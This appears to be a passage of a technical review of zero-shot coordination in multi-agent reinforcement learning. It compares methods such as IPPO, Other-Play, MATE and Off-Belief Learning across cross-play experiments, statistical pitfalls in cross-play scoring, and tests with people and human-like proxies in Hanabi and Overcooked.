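Results in three-player games show that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be misleading on its own. IPPO scored 7.8 in self-play and 0.2 in cross-play. High-entropy IPPO closed the gap, scoring 0.9 in both, but only because its agents all ended the game on the first step. Nine cards in three colours can lie in a square in 1,680 ways, and in 60 of these each colour is already connected, so the agents won about 3.6% of games by luck. The maximum score with three players is 25, and 3.6% of 25 is 0.9.

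Other-Play also worked only within a narrow range of α. With two players, its cross-play score rose from 1.1 at α = 0.01 to 4.8 at α = 0.05, then fell to 0 at α = 0.08, where self-play also collapsed. Current methods fail on the harder versions of the game even in self-play. IPPO scored 0 with 16 cards, and Other-Play scored at most 0.3 with nine cards without the memory aid. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore recommend that ZSC research use the nine-card game with perfect memory for now.

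The researchers also tested how changing partners affects the information in an agent's memory. For each team, they trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict the colours of the cards from the agent's memory layer. The probe did better than chance in self-play but was less accurate in cross-play. An unfamiliar partner therefore seems to disrupt what the memory encodes about the cards, as well as the agent's choice of when to stop. This evidence is indirect because the researchers trained each probe only on self-play games, and the memory may hold the same information in a different form when the partner changes.

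### Choosing among equal cards

In Yōkai and OvercookedV2, agents can learn something from their partner's actions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduces the Card Alignment Game, in which they can't. Two players see the same five cards and have to pick the same one. For seven steps, each player points at cards, but the other doesn't see the pointing. Then both choose a card privately, and they earn 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise.

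IPPO teams agree on a card during training and score perfectly in self-play, but they match only by chance with partners from other runs. Other-Play prevents this kind of agreement by giving each player private names for the colours and positions. Any card can now turn into any other, so a policy that respects the symmetries has to choose each with probability 1/5. Since the players share no information that would link their choices, they match with probability

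$$5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

and no symmetric policy can do better. In the ten-lever game, the 0.9 lever stood out and both players could find it. Here nothing stands out, so removing the conventions leaves the players without any way to choose. Other-Play accordingly scored at chance in both self-play and cross-play.

The paper's own method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), adds a way to choose. It builds on Other-Play and IPPO, and works as follows:

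1. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which marks how strongly it is using each part of the image.
2. On the next step, the partner receives this map as an extra layer of its own image, translated into its private labels.
3. An extra term in training pushes each agent's attention towards the objects that its partner is about to attend to.

The extra term is a cross-entropy between two distributions over the objects *e* in view:

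$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MATE}} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q^{j}_t(e)\,\log p^{i}_t(e)$$

Here *p* is the share of agent *i*'s attention on an object at step *t*, *T* is the length of the game, and *q* is the target, based on where partner *j* will look. The target gives more weight to objects that *j* will attend to sooner. Training requires a detector to identify which objects matter.

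Small differences in attention can then determine the choice. If Alice attends a little more to one card, Bob can see this and shift towards it, and Alice can see his shift in turn. This feedback resembles the way two drivers in the road game settled into a convention over many rounds of training, but in MATE it happens within a single game, where a stranger can take part. Over 48 seeds, MATE averaged 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play.

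The comparison with Other-Play is uneven, because only MATE agents receive information about their partner. The paper partly addresses this by removing one component at a time. Agents stayed at chance if they saw each other's attention but trained without the extra term, or if they trained with the term but could not see their partner's attention. Without Other-Play, the agents went back to perfect self-play and chance-level cross-play. The paper did not test the simpler remedy of letting the players see each other's pointing.

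MATE also scored highest in cross-play in two larger games. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to collect apples together, and several apples are equally good targets. MATE scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for IPPO. In Demo Cook Simple, MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play. High-entropy IPPO scored 125.3 at its best α, with a standard error of 14.4, so MATE's lead could be due to chance. The cooks' views overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps, which limits how much shared attention can help. MATE also needs partners that expose their attention maps, which agents trained by another method would not normally do.

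### Does the gap at very high α contradict the theorem?

For IPPO in the Card Alignment Game, the greedy gap persisted even at α = 100,000. This doesn't contradict the high-entropy theorem, which covers exact gradients and policies that sample their actions. But it is not obvious why greedy teammates still agree with each other when their policies are almost random.

The threshold in this game should be low. If both players favour one card with probability *p* and share the rest equally among the other four, the resting-point formula requires

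$$\log\frac{4p}{1-p} = \frac{5p-1}{4\alpha}$$

The equal policy, *p* = 1/5, always solves this. Solutions that favour one card exist only when α is below about 0.28, so at α = 100,000 an exact learner would give all five cards the same probability. Forkel and colleagues define the greedy version to choose at random among tied actions, so it would score 0.2 in both self-play and cross-play.

As in the ten-lever game, a trained network almost never has an exact tie, so its greedy version always picks whichever card is slightly more probable. This would explain a gap if both teammates slightly favor the same card, and they probably do, because the paper's training procedure uses one set of weights for both players. Two copies of one network pick the same card when they see the same cards, but a network from another run usually picks a different one.

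The sampled scores fit this explanation, since self-play without the greedy step collapsed at large α. The policies had become almost random, as the theorem suggests they would, and taking the most probable action turned the leftover noise back into a convention. One way to check would be to give teammates separate networks. Their noise would then differ, so greedy self-play should also fall to about 0.2 at very high α. This would close the gap between self-play and cross-play without improving cross-play.

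### Agents that adapt while they play

The Test-Time layouts call for agents that learn about their partner during play, and several recent methods try to train such agents. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on recorded games with 36 partners. Each partner had hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes, and the network learned to predict what the best teammate for that partner would do. With a new partner, it reads the last five games the two have played and adjusts its play without changing its weights. It averaged 68.8 points across five Overcooked layouts, compared with 56.3 for the best of the main alternatives. About three quarters of that lead came from one layout, Bothway Coordination, where simple imitation of the recorded teammates did almost as well, with 99.0 points against 101.9.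 The transformer's advantage was clearer in a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes, where it scored 46.0 and the next best method scored 30.2. It improved over about 15 games and recovered within six games after a sudden change of partner. But ZSC allows only one game with a stranger, which this agent begins with no information about its partner.

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) aim to train an agent that adapts to its partner within a single game. They note that an agent trained only with stubborn partners learns to follow whatever convention it meets, even a poor one. They train a self-play population and sort it into conventions by comparing rows of its cross-play matrix. They then train partners that can each follow only some of these conventions, and finally an agent that plays with all of them. This gives the agent a reason to test what its partner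 can do and lead it towards the best convention they both know, or to give way if the partner can't change. They report that the agent outperforms earlier methods when paired with partners that know several conventions. The approach depends on finding conventions in training that resemble those of later partners, so it still needs a varied population.

### How far to trust a cross-play score

Nearly all the cross-play scores in this field come from agents trained with the same program but different seeds. Designers working separately would also make different choices in their code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters in Yōkai. They trained 176 policies, eight seeds for each of 22 implementations, and kept the 11 implementations that averaged at least 5 points in self-play. Besides the network and λ, they varied the discount factor, the learning rate schedule, the starting weights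 and several other details. Other-Play agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations.

The 95% confidence interval for the 4.89 figure runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. Larger losses from changing these details are unlikely, at least for Other-Play in this game. However, all 22 versions came from one team and probably shared much of their code, so they may differ less than programs by separate groups would.

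When ten teams all play one another, their scores fill the 90 off-diagonal cells of a cross-play matrix. Intervals based on the usual standard error assume that these 90 scores are independent, but each team appears in 18 of them.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the score of teams *j* and *k* is

$$X_{jk} = \mu + u_j + u_k$$

where μ is the true average and each *u* is a team's own effect, with standard deviation σ. The average over all pairings of *m* teams then has a standard error of 2σ/√*m*. For ten teams, this is 0.63σ. The usual formula gives about 0.13σ, so it makes the result look almost five times as precise as it is.

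The error is smaller if all teams are equally good and fail only because they have different conventions. In the road game, every team matches half of all other teams, whether it keeps left or right, so one of a team's results doesn't help predict its next one. The usual standard error is still too small by a factor of about 1.4, because the cells for A with B and B with A contain the same result.

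As a remedy, Forkel and colleagues propose using fresh teams for every comparison. With *m* independent measurements, the standard error is then the standard deviation of the results divided by √*m*. But each measurement in a two-player game takes two new teams, so ten teams give only five measurements.

Wolski and colleagues used a version of this method in which a seed plays one partner from each implementation. The results within an implementation are independent, but the same seed seems to enter ten comparisons across implementations, so the interval around 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) may be too narrow.

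They also warn that weak seeds can appear in too many pairings when every seed is paired with every other. In one of their implementations, three of the eight seeds were clearly weaker, and 18 of the 28 pairings (64%) include at least one of them. But splitting the eight seeds into four random pairs gives the same share on average. Using all the pairings therefore doesn't bias the average score, and usually makes it more precise because it includes more games. A study could keep all the pairings and estimate the error by recalculating the average with one whole team left out each time, which would show how much the result depends on each training run.

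## Tasks that do or do not force agents to use their observations

In OvercookedV2 and Yōkai, a team can hardly do well unless its members learn something from each other. In other games, a team can succeed without observing anything, so training gives the agents no reason to watch their partners. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) blame such tasks for the brittle conventions that agents learn. LeRoy and Kolb found that IPPO coped with a new teammate in a drone task, which they attribute to the way IPPO learns.

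### A game that agents can play blind

Tessera and colleagues built the Prediction Game for four agents. On each step, every agent picks one of four actions and predicts what the other three will pick. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. All four share a reward that depends on how many predictions are right.

Each agent can always repeat one action, which the others can learn to predict without observing it. This is easier than learning a good model of the other players, which the game seems to require. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to fix the four agents' actions, and all of them work equally well, so nothing pushes separate training runs toward the same one.

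The researchers trained IPPO agents with separate networks, using ten seeds and an entropy coefficient α of 0.01. They tested networks with and without memory, and a blind version of each that received no observations, not even its own past actions. The blind agents scored almost as well as the others. A blind network without memory gets the same input on every step, so it can only repeat the same action probabilities, and its high score shows that this is enough to do well.

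To measure how far actions depend on observations, Tessera and colleagues used mutual information:

$$I(O;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid O)$$

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of an agent's actions over the game, and *H*(*A* | *O*) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. In the cat/dog game, the mutual information is 1 bit if Alice signals "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, because the pet fully determines her signal. It is 0 if she reveals the pet every time. In the Prediction Game, the maximum is 8 bits, since a choice consists of one action and three predictions with four options each. The trained agents' actions had low mutual information with both their observations and the contents of their memory.

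A low value does not prove that an agent would ignore a change in its partners. If nobody's actions vary, *H*(*A*) is close to zero, and the mutual information must be too. The researchers therefore also replaced two of the four agents with scripted partners, which cycle through the four actions and repeat each one for a set number of steps. These are the average scores:

| IPPO network | With its own team | With two scripted partners |
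|---|---|---|
| Memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents that could see did no better than blind ones when playing with the scripted partners. The size of the drop is consistent with the agents having learned nothing about these partners. An agent that still predicts its remaining teammate correctly and guesses the other two at random gets, on average, 1 + 2 × ¼ = 1.5 of its three predictions right, or half.

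### The same learners with partners that do not adapt

Tessera and colleagues then trained new teams in which two of the four agents were scripted from the start. The scripted agents began each episode at a random point in their cycles, so no fixed prediction could work. Suppose a partner repeats each action three times before changing it. An agent without memory can predict that the partner will repeat its last action and be right two thirds of the time. An agent with memory can count the repeats and predict when the action will change.

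The networks with memory learned to play well, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed to predict the scripted partners. Mutual information also rose clearly for both observations and memory. Agents trained with ordinary IPPO can therefore learn to watch their partners when their reward depends on it.

The researchers changed the training partners, much as fictitious co-play does in Overcooked, but kept the rules of the game the same. They tested the new agents only with the partners they had trained with, so the two learners in a team could still have shared a habit that a stranger would not have.

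Agents can use their observations and still rely on conventions. In the cat/dog game, Alice's signal depends entirely on the pet she sees, but a Bob from another run may misread it. Tessera and colleagues call a policy "grounded" if it depends on observations, which is a weaker condition than relying on information that the rules guarantee. In their Hanabi results, the mutual information between observations and actions was 69% of its maximum, so the agents relied heavily on what they saw. IPPO teams trained at the same α of 0.01 still lose much of their Hanabi score with partners from other runs.

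### What 37 benchmark scenarios require

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in popular benchmarks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, on 37 scenarios with ten seeds each, and agents never shared weights. Besides Hanabi and the two Overcooked games, the scenarios came from MPE (simple games with moving particles), SMAX (a fast imitation of the StarCraft battles) and MABrax, where each agent controls part of a robot's body.

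The table shows in how many scenarios the answer to each of four questions was yes:

| Benchmark | Does memory raise the score? | Does a teammate's information help predict an agent's action? | Are simultaneous actions linked? | Does one agent's past help predict another's action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, older maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
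| SMAX, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

The first column is the easiest to interpret because it rests mainly on a comparison of scores. In 21 of the 37 scenarios, agents with memory did not score reliably better than agents that reacted only to the current observation. A high score in those scenarios doesn't show that an agent can infer hidden facts from what its partners did earlier.

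But these are self-play scores, and memory may matter more with new partners. In Hanabi, memory added only 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant, but it made a large difference to cross-play in experiments by Forkel and colleagues.

The second column is much harder to interpret. It measures whether one agent's history and current observation help predict a teammate's action beyond the teammate's own history and observation. An exact calculation would always show that they don't, because each agent acts only on its own history and its own random draw. Positive results must therefore come from estimating the quantity with limited data, since such an estimate cannot fully account for what the teammate knows.

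The researchers compared each estimate with the average for shuffled actions, but shuffling also removes correlations that an imperfect estimate would pick up. The measure may still be a useful rough indicator. It was positive in one of five Overcooked layouts and nine of eleven OvercookedV2 layouts, which is consistent with OvercookedV2 being designed to give cooks private information.

The measure in the third column has a different weakness: it would miss the simplest kind of convention, in which agents always repeat one action, as in the Prediction Game. Because their actions never vary, the measure would show no link between them.

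### Is the benchmark at fault?

Tessera and colleagues (2025) conclude that when a team can succeed through shortcuts that don't carry over to new partners, the benchmark needs to change rather than the algorithm. Their main evidence is that the same networks learned to use observations once the task required it. They call for games in which agents must act on what they observe and must remember what their partners have done.

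This is a strong objection to treating a self-play score as evidence of coordination skill. It explains cross-play failure less convincingly, since conventions also form in Hanabi, where agents have to use their observations. It is also little help to a designer who can't choose the task, such as one whose delivery robots have to pass each other in a corridor.

Deployed agents may face tasks of either kind. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested simulated drivers from five seeds in all 25 pairings, for several pairs of cities. Cross-play closely matched self-play throughout. The researchers had selected the policies partly for realistic driving, which may have left fewer arbitrary choices on which the seeds could differ.

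*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports the opposite result in Overcooked's Forced Coordination, where self-play agents trained at α = 0.01 were completely incompatible with those trained at 0.05. Success in one task is therefore weak evidence that a training method will produce compatible agents in another.

A convention that doesn't depend on observations can even be useful. Tessera and colleagues (2026) added noise to IPPO agents' observations in two MPE games, and performance fell more in the game where actions depended more on observations. They suggest that agents relying on conventions may tolerate a faulty sensor but fail when a partner changes its behaviour.

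### A new teammate in the drone task

*The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge* (Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues, 2025) introduced HeMAC for teams whose members have different abilities. In LeRoy and Kolb's version, two drones and two observers look for moving targets. Only the drones can reach a target, but they see only a short distance, so the observers, which see further, have to guide them. Reaching a target earns the team 10 points. Agents can also lose points individually, for example when an observer flies too far off the map, so the rewards are not fully shared, unlike in a Dec-POMDP.

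LeRoy and Kolb compared three training methods:

- IPPO gave each of the four agents its own network.
- Shared PPO used one network for both drones and another for both observers.
- Rotation Policy Training gave each agent three policies that learn in different ways: PPO, a value-learning method called DQN, and another policy-gradient method called A2C. At the start of each episode the program picked one policy per agent. The researchers tested only the PPO policies afterwards.

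Each policy trained for three million steps, so the rotating method needed nine million in total. For the test with a new teammate, the program replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with a policy that none of the teams had met in training. This policy had learned with DDQN, a variant of DQN. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations:

| Method | Own team | One agent replaced by DDQN |
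|---|---|---|
| Shared PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating partners | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

IPPO's average performance did not drop when the new teammate joined. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO learned the game rather than the habits of one team. They also judge that the rotating method's lead is not statistically significant, because the standard deviations are large and overlap.

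The standard deviations exceed the means for all three methods, but they measure how much single episodes vary. The uncertainty of a mean also depends on the number of episodes, which the paper does not report. With the figures above, a lead of 45 points would be significant at the 5% level after about 106 independent test episodes per method. Ruling out a loss of 25 points for IPPO with the new teammate would take about 200 episodes in each condition. Even then, the result would apply only to these trained policies, since another training run could produce different results.

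LeRoy and Kolb's test was also easy. They replaced only one of the four agents, so the other three still had partners they knew, and a team with a spare drone and a spare observer may be able to work around one bad member. Tessera and colleagues replaced half the team in the Prediction Game. LeRoy and Kolb could have measured how much the replaced agent mattered by putting an idle agent in its place.

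The experiment also used only one kind of newcomer, which may have just been a good player, since average rewards rose for all three methods when it joined. The newcomer was also not very new to the rotating method, whose training partners had included DQN policies. The experiment did not pair IPPO agents from different seeds, so there is no SP–XP gap to compare with those in Hanabi or Overcooked.

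The task may explain why IPPO coped. When an observer spots a target, the game's rules let nearby drones see it too, so the drones need no private code to understand the information. Dansereau and colleagues also wrote a simple scripted strategy in which observers circle the map and drones fly to the reported positions while avoiding obstacles. IPPO clearly beat this strategy in the easiest challenge, but not in the two harder ones. Much of good play in HeMAC therefore seems to consist of actions that would make sense with almost any teammate.

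### Does learning at the same time prevent conventions?

LeRoy and Kolb give a different explanation. They argue that partners who keep learning also keep changing their behavior, which prevents an agent from settling into an "arbitrary handshake" with them, much as rotating the partners would.

Early in training this may have some effect, since an agent meets clumsy partners before skilled ones. But the partners do not change at random. In the road game, the drivers create the convention by learning at the same time, and once it has formed, neither gets any more practice with a driver who keeps to the other side.

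The explanation also has to account for IPPO's failures elsewhere. Weight sharing may be responsible, since many of those teams trained with copies of themselves. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that this makes private habits easier to form, and they cite the low scores of shared PPO. But shared PPO also scored below zero with its own team. It had not learned the task, so its score with a new teammate is not evidence about private habits.

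Experiments with separate networks provide a better test. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent learners with no shared networks, using an algorithm called Reactor instead of PPO. They then mixed partners from runs that differed only in their seeds, three years before Hu and colleagues named the zero-shot coordination problem. They measured the share of the reward that was lost:

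$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average reward of partners who trained together and $\bar{O}$ is the average for mixed pairs.

In laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a light beam, mixed pairs lost 34.2% of their combined reward on one small map and 71.7% on a larger one. Mixed pairs of the same kind of learners lost only 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both players had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the apple and destination games did not require coordination. Laser tag is partly competitive, so its losses can't be compared directly with those in Hanabi. But the agents learned simultaneously in all three games, and only laser tag produced a large loss.

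The table compares these results with others from studies that used IPPO:

| Study and task | Did teammates share weights? | Result with new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Tessera and colleagues (2025), Prediction Game | No | About half the score lost |
| LeRoy and Kolb, HeMAC | No | No loss on average, with one agent replaced |
| Lanctot and colleagues, laser tag (Reactor) | No | 34% to 72% lost on the maps above |
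| Lanctot and colleagues, collecting apples (Reactor) | No | 0.3% lost |
| Forkel and colleagues, Hanabi at α = 0.01 | Yes | Large loss |
| Gessler and colleagues, Coordination Ring | Yes | More than half the score lost |
| Gessler and colleagues, Asymmetric Advantages | Yes | No loss |

Some results showed large losses and others little or no loss, both with and without shared weights. Agents learned simultaneously in every case, so simultaneous learning cannot be enough to prevent conventions. It might still reduce them in some games, but LeRoy and Kolb did not test this effect separately. A direct test would compare ordinary IPPO with a version in which only one agent learns at a time. Agents from several seeds of each version would then need to play with partners from other runs.

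## Pairing trained agents with people

Researchers also use cross-play as a stand-in for tests with people, which are slow and expensive. Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that agents that fail with partners from other runs of their own training method are unlikely to do better with people. They came to see high cross-play scores as necessary for playing well with people.

A high cross-play score isn't enough to show that agents will coordinate well with people. If every run of a method learned to keep left in the road game, its cross-play score would be perfect, but its agents would crash into everyone who keeps right. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings hold with people. It describes a planned test in which 100 participants will each play alone and with four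 kinds of agent. For now, the evidence comes from smaller studies and from agents trained to imitate people.

### Self-play agents in Overcooked, 2019

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked online and kept 12 to 17 recordings per layout. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a network on each to imitate human play by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the move a person made in each situation. They used one network as a training partner and kept the other, called the human proxy, for testing.

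The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first learned by PPO self-play. The second came from a population of three PPO agents that trained with each other, with copies of the best agents replacing the worst. The third trained by PPO with a model that imitated a person as its partner, and in most layouts it went through a period of self-play first.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker player. To see how much, the researchers trained another PPO agent with the proxy. The self-play agents scored well below this agent, and the agents trained with the other imitation model came closer.

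Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with only one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model earned significantly more than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). The results varied by layout:

| Layout | Agent trained with a human model, playing with people |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Beat both other agents, and also pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Did the same in one seat; in the other, it left most of the work to its partner |
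| Coordination Ring | Beat both other agents, and also pairs of people |
| Forced Coordination | About level with the better of the other two |
| Counter Circuit | About level with the better of the other two |

In the last two layouts the imitation predicted people badly, so training with it helped less.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from these p-values. The researchers left out 41 games, some because the recordings were broken and others because the participants seemed to be testing the AI rather than cooking. With the second group included, the p-value for the comparison with self-play was 0.06.

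The differences between agents were also smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents took the same route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The proxy couldn't learn to make way, so testing with a proxy may make an inflexible agent look worse than it would with a patient person.

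### Twenty Hanabi players, 2020

Hu and colleagues tested two Hanabi bots with 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts. Each person played one game with each bot, in random order, and was told nothing about either. One bot was a published SAD agent trained by self-play. The other was trained by Other-Play, with randomly renamed colours, and had also learned to predict which of its cards were playable.

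Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so the researchers used each deck twice, once with each bot. A different person played each time, so nobody played the same deck with both bots. People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play bot and 15.75 with the Other-Play bot. They lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play bot and 45% with the Other-Play bot. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = 0.004).

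These averages include the points a team had earned before losing its last life. Under strict scoring, 17 of the 20 games with the self-play bot would count as zero, so its average could not exceed 3.75. The limit for the Other-Play bot would be 13.75.

Hu and colleagues had chosen the self-play bot for its unusually good cross-play score of 20.99 with other seeds. It lost more than half of that with people. Agents trained like the Other-Play bot averaged 22.07 in cross-play, so cross-play ranked the two kinds of agent correctly, but a difference of about one point between machines became 6.6 points with people. (The two cross-play figures are only roughly comparable, because the second also mixes network designs.)

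The study tested only one bot per method, and the bots came from separate training efforts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from Other-Play. In a 2017 study, a hand-written agent designed to play with people averaged about 15 points, close to the Other-Play bot's score.

### Human-like proxies in Hanabi

Twenty players are too few to compare many methods, and other researchers can't easily repeat such a test. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built standard test partners from human games, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They made each proxy in three steps:

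1. Collect 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where players follow a published set of strategies called the H-Group conventions.
2. Train a network with memory to predict the players' moves, shuffling the colours at random.
3. Improve this clone by IPPO self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the way it originally played.

The last step minimises

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{IPPO}} + w\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi^{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

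where the first term is the usual IPPO objective written as a loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the proxy's action probabilities move away from the clone's. The weight *w* was between 0.1 and 0.3.

The clones needed improving because they often blundered in unfamiliar situations. When they played with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones did so in 66% and 76%. After the third step, no proxy lost all its lives in more than 0.4% of games.

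The researchers also tried the third step without the penalty. They took a clone that predicted 67% of people's moves in held-out two-player games and trained it by IPPO alone. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and it played poorly with the original clone. With the penalty (*w* = 0.08), accuracy fell only to 57%. A policy that starts with human conventions can therefore lose them in self-play, where nothing rewards it for staying compatible with people.

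To check that the proxies still played like people, the researchers compared their choices with moves from human games. In two-player games, a proxy's most probable move matched the person's 63% of the time, and the person's move was among the proxy's top two 82% of the time. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about the cards they played. In one game that the researchers analyzed move by move, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions 88% of the time. The researchers left testing the proxies with actual people to future work.

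They published only 3,079 of the human games and kept the proxies private, so that nobody could train directly with them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games for each number of players, through an online interface. The table gives mean and then median scores with the proxies under strict scoring:

| Method | Uses human games? | Two players | Three players |
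|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 / 22 | not tested |
| PPO trained with a clone as partner | Yes | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Clone improved by IPPO with the penalty | Yes | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| IPPO | No | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| Clone alone | Yes | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |
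| Proxies with each other | Yes, the full set | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 |

Off-Belief Learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without using any human games. Other-Play had a median of 19 but a mean of only 13.91, which means the worse half of its games averaged less than 9 points. Many of those games must have ended in zero, so with a human-like partner this agent tended either to do well or to fail completely.

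Off-Belief Learning, Other-Play and IPPO rank in the same order here as in most cross-play experiments between machines, but the sizes of their scores are harder to predict. The IPPO agent averaged 10.16 with the proxies, while the IPPO teams of Muglich and colleagues averaged 4.02 with each other. The training settings may differ, and Dizdarević and colleagues tested only one IPPO seed, but the comparison suggests that a self-play agent may score higher with human-like partners than with other self-play agents. The proxies may be easier partners because they remember what has happened in the game and can respond to surprising moves.

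The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, for 100 games. In two-player games it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. With three players it scored more than 14 with or without the description, slightly above all the trained agents. Current language models may perform differently, but the two-player improvement shows that an agent can benefit from being told people's conventions.

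### Why Off-Belief Learning agents suit human partners

Fukushima and Puphal offer a possible explanation for the high score of Off-Belief Learning. For 21 kinds of situation, they measured how far the failure rate of plays fell below the rate predicted from the literal content of the hints, both for people and for agents at each level of Off-Belief Learning. In 11 kinds, this gap was larger for people than for agents at any level. In the other ten, the average difference between people and agents was 15.9 percentage points at level 1, which reads hints literally, but only 4.1 at level 2. One step of inference from literal play therefore seems to reproduce most of the conventions that people and these agents share.

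The largest remaining differences involved hints that point to a card they do not touch. For example, Alice might hint a red 2 before the red 1 is on the table, and Bob might conclude that his newest card is the missing red 1. When people played a card right after a colour hint had touched a different one, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, compared with 14 points for level 5 agents. Such plays make up under 3% of the total, which may be why agents that never learned this convention can still score well with human-like partners.

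### People's scores and ratings in later Overcooked studies

Jha and colleagues also paired people with their agents, which had trained across many generated kitchens. The agents scored higher than those from population-based methods, and participants rated them as better partners than the agents from every other method in the study. The advantage in ratings covered more methods than the advantage in scores, so people may not always prefer the highest-scoring partner. In a Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues (2021), which Fukushima and colleagues summarise, people also preferred rule-based agents to reinforcement learning agents, although their scores were similar.

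Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games with agents from five seeds per method. State-Blocked Coordination, which had also done well in cross-play, scored highest on all five standard layouts, both with people and with human proxies. Cross-play results therefore favored the right method in this case. Human-agent teams generally scored lower than agent-agent teams, which the researchers attributed to differences in people's experience with Overcooked.

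People may also follow no single convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a set of agents with different conventions and then an agent that could play with all of them. In Coordination Ring, 25 people scored higher with this agent than people did with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The paper also compared 5,000 situations from these games with the conventions in the training set. In 2,349 of them (47%), one convention was more than 50% likely, and in the rest, none was. This fits Carroll and colleagues' observation that people in this layout, unlike self-play agents, had no preferred direction. An agent that has only practised with partners who stick to one direction may therefore be poorly prepared for people.

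### High-entropy IPPO has not yet been tested with people

No published study appears to have tested high-entropy IPPO with people or human proxies. Forkel and colleagues paired trained policies only with each other, and their near-perfect Hanabi scores come from those pairings. The IPPO agent that played with the Hanabi proxies is a poor substitute for high-entropy IPPO, because it had no memory and used JaxMARL's standard settings.

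The closest evidence may be the 2019 Overcooked study. Carroll and colleagues list an entropy coefficient of 0.1 for their self-play agents, ten times the usual 0.01, and a starting value of 0.5 for their population agents. Both kinds of agent still did far worse with the human proxy than with themselves. But the paper reports no cross-play between seeds, so we can't tell whether this much entropy made separate runs compatible.

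The Hanabi challenge would make it fairly easy to test trained agents with people directly. It would also be a good test of whether cross-play scores predict performance with people, because high-entropy IPPO slightly outscores Off-Belief Learning when machines play together. Almost perfect cross-play shows that the runs have learned compatible conventions, but these could still differ from the ones players on hanab.live use.

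### Names, order and habit

People often coordinate by relying on shared names for a game's actions, which zero-shot coordination deliberately leaves out. Hu and colleagues contrast zero-shot coordination with focal points, choices that stand out because of what people already know. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York City might both go to the same landmark, even though many other places would work equally well.

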